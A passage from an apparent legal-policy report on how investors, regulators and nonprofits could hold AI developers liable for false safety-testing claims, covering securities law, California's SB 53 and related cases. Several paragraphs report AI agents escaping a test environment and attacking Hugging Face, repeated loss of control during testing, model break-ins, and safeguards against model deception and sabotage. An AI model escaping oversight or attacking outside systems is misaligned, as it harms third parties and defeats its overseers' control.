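The Supreme Court has accepted one other shortcut for proving reliance, and it doesn't require a stock market. In *Affiliated Ute Citizens v. United States* (1972), members of the Ute tribe sold shares in an unlisted company that managed some of the tribe's assets. Two bank employees who arranged the sales didn't tell them that outsiders were paying more for the same shares. The Court held that the sellers did not have to prove reliance, because the case was mainly about a failure to disclose. It is hard to prove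 what you would have done with information you never had. The sellers only had to show that the hidden fact was material and that the bank employees had a duty to reveal it.

An OpenAI investor who never heard about a failed test is in a weaker position, because *Macquarie* later ruled out private suits over pure omissions. If a developer says nothing about its tests, investors would not have to prove reliance, but they would have nothing to sue over. If it publishes a system card that leaves out the failed test, they can sue over a half-truth, but a judge may decide that the case is about what the card said and require each investor to prove that she read it.

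The Ninth Circuit took roughly that approach in 2021, in a suit over bonds that Volkswagen had sold privately to institutions. Volkswagen had hidden the software that let its diesel cars cheat on emissions tests, which looks like a very clear failure to disclose. But because the investors also complained about Volkswagen's statements on its cars and the environment, the court refused to presume reliance. A complaint over a system card would nearly always allege a false or misleading statement as well, so a class of private investors in California will rarely get the presumption under *Affiliated Ute*.

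### What happened at Uber, Theranos and Nate

A pension fund for firefighters in Irving, Texas, tried to bring a class action against Uber before the company was listed. The fund had joined a partnership in February 2016 that bought Uber's preferred shares. It sued under a California law that doesn't require actual reliance, which avoided the problem most likely to defeat a class under Rule 10b-5.

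In 2017 a former Uber engineer described sexual harassment at the company, Google's affiliate Waymo sued it over trade secrets, and the *New York Times* exposed Greyball, a program Uber used to avoid officials in places where its service was restricted. Other scandals followed. Investors had valued Uber at up to $68 billion in mid-2016, but in November 2017 a group led by SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, offered to buy shares from existing holders at a price that implied a valuation of $48 billion.

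The fund still lost on loss causation. In *Irving Firemen's Relief & Retirement Fund v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (2021), the Ninth Circuit judges objected that the fund had lumped together more than 60 statements and at least eight scandals without connecting the fall in value to any one of them. The fund's own chart of mutual funds' valuations of their Uber shares further weakened its case, because every mutual fund listed had kept or raised its valuation after each of the first three scandals.

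That inference is a little harsh. Mutual funds revalue private holdings periodically and with little information, so an unchanged figure could mean that nobody had yet worked out how the news affected the holding's value. The court said it didn't require an immediate fall, but the Irving fund had presented these valuations as reliable and couldn't explain why they moved in different directions. Given this ruling, an investor in a private AI developer would do better to sue over one false test result and look for a funding round or write-down soon afterwards in which somebody attributes the lower price to that result.

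The falsehood at Theranos, a blood-testing company, was closer to a false claim about testing an AI model. Theranos, which raised more than $700 million, told investors that its own analyser could run a full range of tests on a few drops of blood. According to the SEC, the analyser could run only a small number of them, and the company ran most patients' tests on other manufacturers' equipment.

The hedge fund Partner Fund Management, which had invested about $96 million in Theranos, sued on its own in Delaware in 2016. It settled the next year, reportedly for about $43 million, while Theranos still had money to pay. Smaller investors who had gone through intermediary funds brought a class action in California, again under state law. A federal judge refused to certify the class in 2018, and Theranos dissolved that September.

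The SEC charged Theranos, its founder Elizabeth Holmes and its former president Ramesh Balwani in March 2018. Holmes settled without admitting the allegations, paying $500,000, giving up her voting control and accepting a ten-year ban on running a listed company. Prosecutors later convicted both executives of fraud. But the SEC acted more than two years after the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that the technology didn't work as advertised.

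The AI start-up Nate offered an app that was supposed to complete purchases on any shopping website automatically. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors, and the SEC filed a parallel case. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. They also alleged that Saniger restricted access to the internal figures. If he did, that would be strong evidence that he knew the automation claims were false, and it would explain why investors who put in more than $40 million did not know.

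Nate had run out of money by then, and Theranos was close to it when the SEC acted. When a company collapses, it is clear that its investors lost money. But a frontier developer could exaggerate its safety testing for years while its revenue was real and its valuation rose, and its investors would have much less reason to complain.

### Suing through a listed backer

Some of OpenAI's backers are listed, and their share prices can react to news about OpenAI. SoftBank's shares fell 13 per cent in a day when the *New York Times* reported in June that OpenAI might delay its IPO, according to The Decoder. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft's shares trade in an efficient market, so its shareholders would have the presumption of reliance. If they could sue OpenAI over its system cards, OpenAI's lack of a listing would hardly matter.

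Two appeals courts have ruled out most suits of this kind. In *Menora Mivtachim v. Frutarom* (2022), the plaintiffs owned shares in International Flavors & Fragrances, an American company that had bought Frutarom, an Israeli rival. They alleged that Frutarom had lied before the deal about its growth and its compliance with anti-bribery laws, and that these lies inflated the price of the buyer's shares. The Second Circuit held that they couldn't sue Frutarom because they had not bought its shares. Cadwalader's *Securities Litigation Alert* (2023) explains that the court rejected a looser test, under which investors could sue if the false statement had a direct relationship to the shares they bought.

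The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2024 in a case over the electric-car maker Lucid. The investors had bought shares in Churchill Capital Corp IV, a shell company set up to take a private business public by merging with it. They said Lucid had exaggerated how many cars it would make. Bloomberg Law's *SPAC Investors Lack Standing to Sue Over Lucid Motors Production* (2024) quotes the judge's explanation that they "would need to have purchased or sold Lucid stock", which they couldn't have done on an exchange because Lucid was private at the time. The trial judge had dismissed the case because she thought the statements were immaterial. The D&O Diary (2024) notes that the appeals court did not rule on that question.

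Microsoft's shareholders have a weaker case against OpenAI than Churchill's shareholders had against Lucid. Churchill had no other business, and people bought its shares largely as a bet on its merger with Lucid. If those shareholders were too far removed from Lucid to sue it, Microsoft's are even further removed from OpenAI, because Microsoft also sells software, cloud computing and video games.

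Labaton calls the *Frutarom* rule novel and warns that it may encourage fraud. The firm represents investors, but its warning is reasonable for mergers, where a target's lies can cost the buyer's shareholders money. The argument for the rule is that liability would otherwise have no obvious limit. Hundreds of listed companies build products on OpenAI's models. If one false system card inflated all of their share prices, OpenAI could face a class action from each company's shareholders.

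It is less clear what these rulings mean for a developer that a listed company controls. In the Cruise case, a judge in Michigan let GM's shareholders sue Cruise over its own statements. Neither appeals court's ruling binds that judge, and Cruise, unlike OpenAI, was a subsidiary of a listed company, so a statement about its cars was arguably also a statement about GM's business. An Alphabet shareholder could make the same argument about Google DeepMind, but would normally not need to, because Alphabet usually publishes the claims itself.

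When the developer is not listed, shareholders of a listed backer can still sue the backer over its own statements. If Microsoft told its shareholders that a model in its products had passed certain tests, that would be Microsoft's own statement, even if it had copied the sentence from OpenAI. Under *Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the person who "makes" a statement is the one with ultimate authority over it. The shareholders would also have to show that someone at Microsoft knew the claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A partner that had simply trusted OpenAI's system card probably was not reckless. Microsoft would take a much greater legal risk if it said it had "independently verified" the results.

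The loss would also be hard to detect. If a backer worth $3 trillion owned a quarter of a developer worth $1.25 trillion, news of a faked test that cut the developer's value by 10 per cent would cost the backer about $31 billion, or only 1 per cent of its own value. If the backer's shares often move by that much in a day, an event study won't distinguish the effect of the news from chance.

### Employees and buyers in private resales

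OpenAI's employees own shares too, and can sometimes sell them. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reported in June that the company was working towards a tender offer, in which investors offer to buy shares from existing holders at a set price. If OpenAI was hiding a bad test result at the time, an employee who sold benefited from an inflated price. An employee who turned down the offer because she believed the system card may lose a great deal later, but she can't sue under Rule 10b-5, because the Supreme Court held in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975) that only people who bought or sold can.

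An employee might argue that she bought her shares with her labour, and courts have disagreed about when that counts as a purchase. Her case is stronger if she paid to exercise options after the false claim. She may also have received more information than an outsider, since SEC rules require a private company that issues more than $10 million of securities to its staff in a year to give them accounts and a description of the risks.

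Outsiders can also buy shares from employees, or buy into a special-purpose vehicle, a company or partnership that exists only to hold the shares. OpenAI warned in 2025 that it would not recognise transfers made without its consent, so some of these buyers may own nothing that it has to honour. After *Frutarom* and *Lucid*, a person who invests in a vehicle may also be unable to sue the developer, because she bought an interest in the vehicle rather than the developer's shares. In the LifeVoxel case the vehicle itself was among the plaintiffs, which avoids this problem if the vehicle's manager is willing to sue.

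| Person who loses money | Has she bought OpenAI's own securities? | Her main difficulty under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund that bought from OpenAI | Yes | Proving its own reliance and a loss |
| Person who bought from an employee | Yes, if the transfer is valid | The same, with less information |
| Investor in a special-purpose vehicle | No, the vehicle has | Persuading the vehicle's manager to sue |
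| Employee who kept shares she already had | Not in reliance on the false claim | Holders can't sue |
| Microsoft shareholder | No | *Frutarom* and *Lucid* |

### Developers and investors abroad

Whether investors can sue under American securities law over a false system card depends partly on where they bought their securities. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York over alleged fraud at its mortgage business in Florida. The Supreme Court held that investors can use Rule 10b-5 only if they bought securities listed on an American exchange, or bought other securities in the United States. It didn't matter that much of the alleged deception had happened in Florida.

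Rule 10b-5 protects some buyers of Chinese developers' shares but not others. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, trades in both New York and Hong Kong. Someone who bought its shares in New York can sue under the rule, but someone who bought in Hong Kong can't, even if both read the same false claim on the same day. For an unlisted laboratory, courts look at where the buyer and seller became bound to the deal, or where ownership changed hands, to decide whether the rule applies. Where an American fund signs a deal to invest in a French laboratory can therefore affect whether the rule protects it.

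*Morrison* also rules out many of the suits that *Frutarom* and *Lucid* left possible. SoftBank's shares may respond more to news about OpenAI than those of OpenAI's other large listed backers, but SoftBank is listed in Tokyo. People who bought shares there can't use the rule even if SoftBank knowingly repeated a false claim. In a 2018 case against Toshiba, the Ninth Circuit left a narrow opening for investors who buy receipts for Japanese shares over the counter in the United States and can connect the company's fraud to those purchases.

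### Whether large private companies should have to disclose more

Several law professors think that companies this large should not escape so much of securities law by staying private. Jennifer Fan, in *Regulating Unicorns* (2016), proposed additional disclosure for private start-ups worth at least $1 billion. Elizabeth Pollman, in *Private Company Lies* (2020), argues that courts and scholars have developed securities fraud law almost entirely with listed companies in mind, and that the growth of private markets has left much of the economy with little scrutiny. She favours more public oversight and enforcement. Verity Winship's *Private Company Fraud* (2020) examines the SEC's role in policing such companies. Another approach is to change how the law counts shareholders, so that an investment vehicle with 900 investors no longer counts as one shareholder.

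The usual objection is that private investors have chosen to do without these protections, and can bargain for information or refuse to invest. Public reports are also expensive and useful to competitors. In *Unicorniphobia* (2023), Platt doubts that large private companies are more likely to cause harm than listed ones, and thinks that forcing them into public markets may not make them behave better.

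OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised a different objection, that staying private lets the company be more careful. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying in September that "everything happening with safety" made this an "ill-advised moment" to list. He said OpenAI has to be free to make choices that don't clearly benefit its shareholders, and that it had discussed pausing as its models reached new levels of ability. A company with a daily share price might find a pause harder to defend.

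This argument has some merit, but safety was not the only reason for the delay. The Decoder reports that in June OpenAI's advisers were recommending a delay because technology shares were volatile and SpaceX's had done badly since its IPO. Friar told staff in August that the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility. According to Fortune (2025), Altman had said the previous December that he was "0%" excited about running a public company and that it might be "really annoying" for OpenAI to be one. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed training for more than a month to improve security, and they still bought more than $100 billion of its shares.

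Having no public shareholders would give OpenAI the freedom Altman wants to pause without explaining itself to the market, but it would also let the company skip a test without much fear of a class action. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI to use that freedom to pause rather than to skip tests. OpenAI may not stay private for long, since it now expects to list in the first half of 2027. If it had never corrected a false claim from 2026, people who bought shares on the exchange could argue that the claim was still holding up the price.

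The disclosure proposals would mostly produce financial accounts and descriptions of risk. A private developer could file both without reporting a single safety test, a gap that the proposals' critics rarely mention. To address it, Congress could require large developers, listed or not, to file their system cards with the SEC. Section 18 of the 1934 Act already lets investors sue over false statements in some filings without proving that the company meant to deceive them, although the company can avoid liability by showing that it acted in good faith and didn't know the statement was false.

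But an investor who sues under Section 18 has to show that she actually relied on the filing and that the falsehood affected the price she paid. More filings would not create an efficient market or a daily share price, so a class would remain hard to certify. They would mainly benefit investors large enough to sue alone and the SEC, which can bring a fraud case without proving that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

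## What government enforcers can do about false safety claims

Government enforcers other than the SEC can also act on a false safety claim without proving reliance or an investor's loss, even if the developer's shares don't trade on an exchange.

| Tool | Who enforces it | Which developers | False statements it covers | Maximum penalty | Can private parties sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
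| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | State attorney general | Frontier developers, listed or not; penalties only above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risk, its management, and compliance with the safety framework | $1 million per violation | Not for penalties; otherwise unclear |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State attorney general | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |
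| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027, with audits from 2028) | State attorney general | The same as California | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |
| Federal securities law | SEC | Any that sells securities in the US, listed or not | Anything material to investors | A set sum per violation or the company's gain, whichever is larger | Yes, mainly under Rule 10b-5 and Section 11 |
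| Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Any that sells to customers, listed or not | Anything likely to affect a customer's choice | Usually no fine for a first offence; over $50,000 for each breach of an order | No |
| White House commitments on auditors | Nobody | Six companies, including unlisted OpenAI | None | None | No |

### The three state laws

SB 53 is the model for the other two state laws. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misstate whether it is following its own safety framework.

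The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes human control. A false claim that a chatbot never encourages self-harm would normally fall outside the ban.

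Within those limits, the ban is broader than Rule 10b-5. It covers a remark in an interview even if no investor could have heard it, and it applies to a developer that exaggerates a danger as well as one that plays it down. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so an executive who sincerely repeated a test result after ignoring an obvious warning could break this law without committing fraud. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers added the exception while revising the bill and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million.

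SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer promises in its framework to run a test before every release and then skips it, the attorney general can seek a penalty even if nobody said anything false. Investors suing over the skipped test would have to find a misleading statement and prove that someone knew it was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

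Under all three laws, a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage. Otherwise almost any bad news could count as a catastrophe, since $1 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's market value. Shareholders can still sue, because the laws leave other legal rights and remedies intact.

New York's law originally allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But the New York law is stricter about vague frameworks. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" topics such as danger thresholds and outside testing, while the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A new office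 in the state's financial regulator can also require developers to publish more, under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a significant new duty. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must report material departures from the law's requirements, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Because the ban on false statements is in the same section as the audit requirement, auditors may have to check whether the developer's public claims about catastrophic risk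 were true. An auditor could satisfy that duty with a few interviews or with a thorough search of test logs, so how closely claims are checked will depend largely on the standards auditors adopt.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer makes the same false claim in a system card, a blog post and an interview, and courts count three violations. Once all three laws are in force, it could owe at most $3 million in California and $7 million each in New York and Illinois, $17 million in total. With revenue of $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in that much in about three hours.

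### The SEC, the FTC and the promised auditors

The SEC can demand a developer's test logs before it files a case, whereas investors normally can't get them until their suit survives a motion to dismiss. If a company makes a false statement while selling securities, the SEC sometimes needs to prove only carelessness. It can also pursue companies whose shares were never publicly traded, as the Theranos and Nate cases show.

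The SEC's AI cases so far have mostly concerned AI washing, or overstating how much AI a company uses or how well it works. The first two, in March 2024, were against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, which together paid $400,000. No SEC case over a frontier developer's safety tests appears to be public. To bring one, the agency would still have to show that the false claim mattered to investors, which would be easier in a case against Anthropic than in one against Alphabet.

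The FTC polices deceptive claims to customers and doesn't have to prove intent. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If an advertisement refers to tests, the company must have run them. A developer that told customers "our model can't help anyone build a weapon" without testing the model would have broken the rule even if the claim turned out to be true. The FTC's case could therefore be much simpler than an investor's.

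In April 2025, the FTC announced a case against Workado, which had advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 per cent accurate. The agency said independent testing found it 53 per cent accurate on general text. The case ended with an order barring unsupported claims, but no fine. The FTC usually can't fine a first offender, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of getting refunds for customers. Breaking an order is much more expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier FTC order on privacy.

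Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired on time might spend its first month without knowing what to check the company against.

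The accord has no penalties, but companies could still face legal action over what they say about it. If a developer announced that an outside auditor had approved its safety controls, when the auditor had seen only a slide presentation, the FTC could call the claim deceptive. Investors could also sue over it.

### Complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against behaviour such as deception and sabotage for models with this rating, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried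 to clarify it in the model's safety report.

An ambiguous framework gives the company a good defence, because it can argue that its reading was reasonable. The defence is also odd, since the company wrote the framework. California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53, for this release or anything else.

The state has sued OpenAI under older laws instead. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state says OpenAI actually missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, failed to follow its internal policies,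 and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

The California attorney general's suit against OpenAI is probably the closest any official has come to suing a frontier developer over false claims about testing. The allegations are unproven. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major laboratory has found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

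The front page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The law treats loss of control of a model as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. SB 53 also has a separate ban on false statements, which might still have applied to OpenAI's assurances.

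The older law may also allow larger penalties. Its maximum is $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations at that rate would match SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, based on hundreds of thousands of misleading communications. If a court counted a separate violation for each Californian who received a false safety claim, an AI developer could also face a very large penalty, although judges have wide discretion to set a lower amount.

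Florida had already sued OpenAI in June under product liability law and the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* notes that it is uncertain whether the state's legal theories will work, since product liability law developed around physical goods. According to State AG Report, the state alleges that OpenAI failed to warn users about risks including self-harm, violence and addiction, and wants damages, refunds and civil penalties. State laws on catastrophic risk mostly don't cover these dangers, so general consumer law fills a large gap.

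Other states may follow. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which a group of attorneys general told OpenAI that its conduct may have violated consumer protection and privacy laws.

### Suits by customers and nonprofits

Customers can sue a developer for false advertising. In 2026, a court let customers pursue claims over the usage limits on Anthropic's Claude. Usage limits suit this kind of case because they are part of what customers paid for, and customers can count how much usage they received.

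Harm from a false safety claim is harder to prove. A customer would have to show that she bought the product, or paid more for it, because she believed the claim. Suppose 10 million people each paid $20 a month for three months while a developer was advertising a faked test result, and an economist found that the advertising had raised the price by 5 per cent. Customers would have overpaid by $30 million in total, compared with the $900 million in damages that investors had in the earlier example of the missing safety tests.

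SB 53 may also give Californian customers a way to sue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's and Illinois's laws expressly rule out private suits, while California's only reserves the penalties to its attorney general. California's Unfair Competition Law sometimes lets people who have lost money sue over a violation of another law, even one that gives them no right to sue. A customer could therefore argue that a false statement about catastrophic risk was an unlawful business practice, but could win only a refund or a court order. Shareholders probably can't do the same, because a state appeals court held in 2004 that the Unfair Competition Law doesn't cover securities transactions.

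Four nonprofits are using this law to try to stop companies from developing more advanced AI systems. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They are asking for a court order and are not seeking money.

The nonprofits' case in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* hardly depends on false statements by the companies. The nonprofits quote the companies' warnings about catastrophe at length, say that the companies "are not wrong", and argue that a business has no right to keep building a dangerous product that it admits it can't reliably control.

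To win, the nonprofits need to prove at least that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, and that the conduct was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The first is easier than it sounds, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it diverted staff time to deal with a practice that threatened its mission. To show that the conduct was unlawful, the nonprofits could cite laws against hacking, but the companies would reply that nobody intended the models to break into anything. Courts often decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness, which for frontier AI would mean weighing a disputed chance of human extinction against possible medical breakthroughs.

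California judges can also decline to hear cases under this law that would require them to set complex policy. The companies will probably argue that the legislature considered these same dangers in SB 53 and chose to require disclosure instead of halting AI development. This argument is strong, but a shareholder suit over a false test result largely avoids it, because a judge can decide whether a company lied about the result without deciding whether development should continue.

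### How public and private cases help each other

After the Supreme Court's decision in *Macquarie*, a developer could avoid liability under Rule 10b-5 by saying nothing about its tests. State law now makes that much harder. When a large developer releases a new model, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which it can do in a system card. A developer that skipped a biological weapons test required by its framework must therefore admit that it skipped the test, leave that out of the report, or lie. If it lies, both the attorney general and investors can challenge the statement.

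Cruise had a similar duty to report crashes to federal safety regulators, but it left out of one report that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Without the duty to report, it might have kept quiet.

The state laws also preserve evidence. Developers may redact trade secrets and dangerous details from their published reports, but they must keep the redacted information for five years. An investor has at most five years from the false statement to sue under Rule 10b-5, so that information should normally still exist when she files. Investors may still struggle to obtain evidence. All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries. SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations to the attorney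 general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not employees who call the investors' lawyers.

Official complaints can reveal facts that investors could not have found themselves. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says it obtained this admission even though OpenAI refused to give details and answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. If OpenAI goes public in 2027, investors will be able to compare the description of testing in its prospectus with whatever the state has found.

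A government victory in court can help investors even more. After the SEC proved in its own lawsuit that a company's proxy statement was materially false, the Supreme Court held in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979) that shareholders in a class action could use that finding to stop the company from disputing the point again. But companies usually settle with the government, often without admitting anything, which leaves investors to prove the falsehood themselves.

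The timing of an official case also affects what investors can recover. In the Ninth Circuit, a fall in the share price on news of an investigation isn't enough to prove loss causation, because an investigation shows only that officials suspect wrongdoing. The fall can count if later news confirms their suspicions. Shareholders of a listed developer would therefore be unwise to sue as soon as an attorney general announces a subpoena.

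Investors can make a violation far more expensive than the state laws do. In the example with $900 million in damages, the class settled for $45 million, 45 times California's maximum penalty for a single false statement. Government penalties and investor suits can also accumulate, as they did for Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. On the day in 2019 that the FTC announced its $5 billion penalty, the SEC announced a $100 million penalty over Facebook's misleading risk disclosures, and investors were already pursuing a class action.

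### The risk that developers publish less

A developer that faces three state attorneys general, two federal agencies and several groups of private plaintiffs has good reason to let its lawyers rewrite its system cards. The state laws require it to publish something, but a summary is enough, and they don't specify which tests it must run. It could replace a two-hundred-page system card with two cautious pages and still comply.

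The duty to follow a framework creates a similar problem, because a promise to run "appropriate evaluations" is much harder to break than a promise to run fifteen specific tests. New York's requirement that frameworks be detailed should help. So should the rule in all three laws that a developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, which means it can still weaken its promises, but only publicly.

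Voluntary disclosures are in the greatest danger. Anthropic's assessment of its models' break-ins in September went well beyond a summary and gave critics and potential plaintiffs a great deal of material. The nonprofits have since used Anthropic's own warnings against it in court, as the company had told investors might happen. Their complaint cites a version of the prospectus that Anthropic had filed two days earlier, in which the company wrote that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

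False-statement laws should not deter this kind of candour very much, because a company that honestly and reasonably describes a danger hasn't broken them. The nonprofits' theory is more worrying because, if a judge accepted a company's own warnings as grounds to shut it down, other developers would quickly stop giving such warnings, and investors and officials would know less about the risks.

Legislators could reduce the pressure by protecting voluntary reports of failed tests from use in some lawsuits. But a company might then disclose a failure mainly to gain the protection. A narrower rule could protect prompt and accurate reports while leaving companies fully liable for earlier statements that the reports prove false.

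## Judging whether such suits change company behaviour

Investors do not appear to have sued any frontier developer over its safety tests, so there is no direct evidence yet of how a developer would react to such a suit. The indirect evidence comes from dozens of investor class actions over other statements about AI, and from research on whether the threat of a class action makes companies more truthful in their accounts and forecasts.

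### What the AI suits are about

Between 2021 and March 2026, investors filed 87 securities class actions over statements about AI, according to *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), a review by the consultancy Charles River Associates. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026), which draws on a database at Stanford Law School, reports fewer in every full year.

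| Year | CRA | Cornerstone Research |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14 | 8 |
| 2022 | 13 | 6 |
| 2023 | 9 | 7 |
| 2024 | 23 | 15 |
| 2025 | 21 | 16 |
| 2026 | 7 (to March) | 15 (to June) |

The counts differ largely because researchers define an AI suit differently. CRA's team searched court dockets for terms such as "machine learning", read the latest complaint in each case, and kept any suit with at least one allegation about AI. Shah, Riper and Nasta, in *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025*, were stricter. They started from Stanford's list, dropped seven companies whose investors had made no specific allegation about AI, and arrived at 51 suits for 2020 to 2025. CRA's team kept one of those seven, Sema4, a diagnostic testing company that mentions AI in its mission statement.

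The measured trend depends on how suits are counted. The yearly number rose by half between 2021 and 2025 by CRA's count, and doubled by Cornerstone's. All the counts show a jump in 2024, including one by the law firm DLA Piper. Its *AI-related securities class action filings are on the rise* (2025) lists 7 suits in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 by mid-September 2025.

In 67 of CRA's 87 cases, investors alleged that the company had exaggerated demand for its AI products, its ability to make money from them, or their effect on its results. Investors alleged AI washing in 37 of the 87. Shah and colleagues found AI washing in 65 per cent of their cases, but they define the term more broadly, to include false claims that AI was driving growth.

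Only seven of the 87 cases alleged that a company had misrepresented how it or an outside body tested its technology, or what the tests found. A suit over a system card would fall into this category. CRA's example is Evolv, which makes AI scanners that screen people entering buildings for weapons. Its investors alleged that an outside body's report on the scanners had a public version and a different private one, and that Evolv had concealed its part in shaping the public version. They also alleged that the scanners missed certain knives, some bomb components and every micro-compact pistol, according to DLA Piper. An AI developer would face very similar allegations if it secretly edited an outside evaluator's findings before publication.

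A few other suits concern physical safety, including those over Tesla's and Cruise's self-driving technology. But investors' lawyers have been suing where the money is. In the first half of 2026, Cornerstone Research found five new AI suits about data centres and none about self-driving vehicles.

*Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 559 federal court opinions in which AI was central to the dispute. Shareholders and other investors made up about 7 per cent of the plaintiffs. Yu and colleagues found no disputes under the heading "Safety and Certification". That is not very surprising, because the heading comes from a list of problems for policymakers and mainly concerns certifying AI systems as safe, which courts can't do. They put cases about people harmed by AI under a different heading.

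### How the AI suits have ended

Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review* gives the outcomes of AI suits as percentages, but these are based on too few cases to provide much evidence.

| Year filed | AI suits | Dismissed | Settled | Still going at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2022 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
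| Total | 36 | 14 | 8 | 14 |

Of the 22 suits that had ended, the company won a dismissal in 14 and paid in eight. Judges dismissed a smaller share of the AI suits from 2021 and 2022 than of other suits from those years, according to Cornerstone Research, but two more dismissals among the eight AI suits from 2021 would have reversed the comparison for that year. For suits filed in 2023, judges dismissed a larger share of the AI cases than of the rest. Across all securities class actions, dismissals rose from 105 in 2024 to 139 in 2025, according to Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends in 2025* (2026).

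The AI settlements have mostly been small. Shah and colleagues found eight with final amounts by the end of January 2026, ranging from $1.3 million to $189 million. The median was about $4 million, compared with nearly $13 million for all securities class actions in recent years.

The $189 million settlement, which makes up more than 70 per cent of the total, came from a safety case against TuSimple, a developer of self-driving trucks. One of its trucks crashed on an Arizona motorway in 2022. Investors alleged, among other things, that the company had exaggerated its commitment to safety and rushed its testing to get ahead of more careful rivals. If a frontier developer is sued over its tests, the complaint may contain similar allegations. The settlement shows that investors can get a large sum from a safety case, but a single settlement can't establish that such cases pay better than others.

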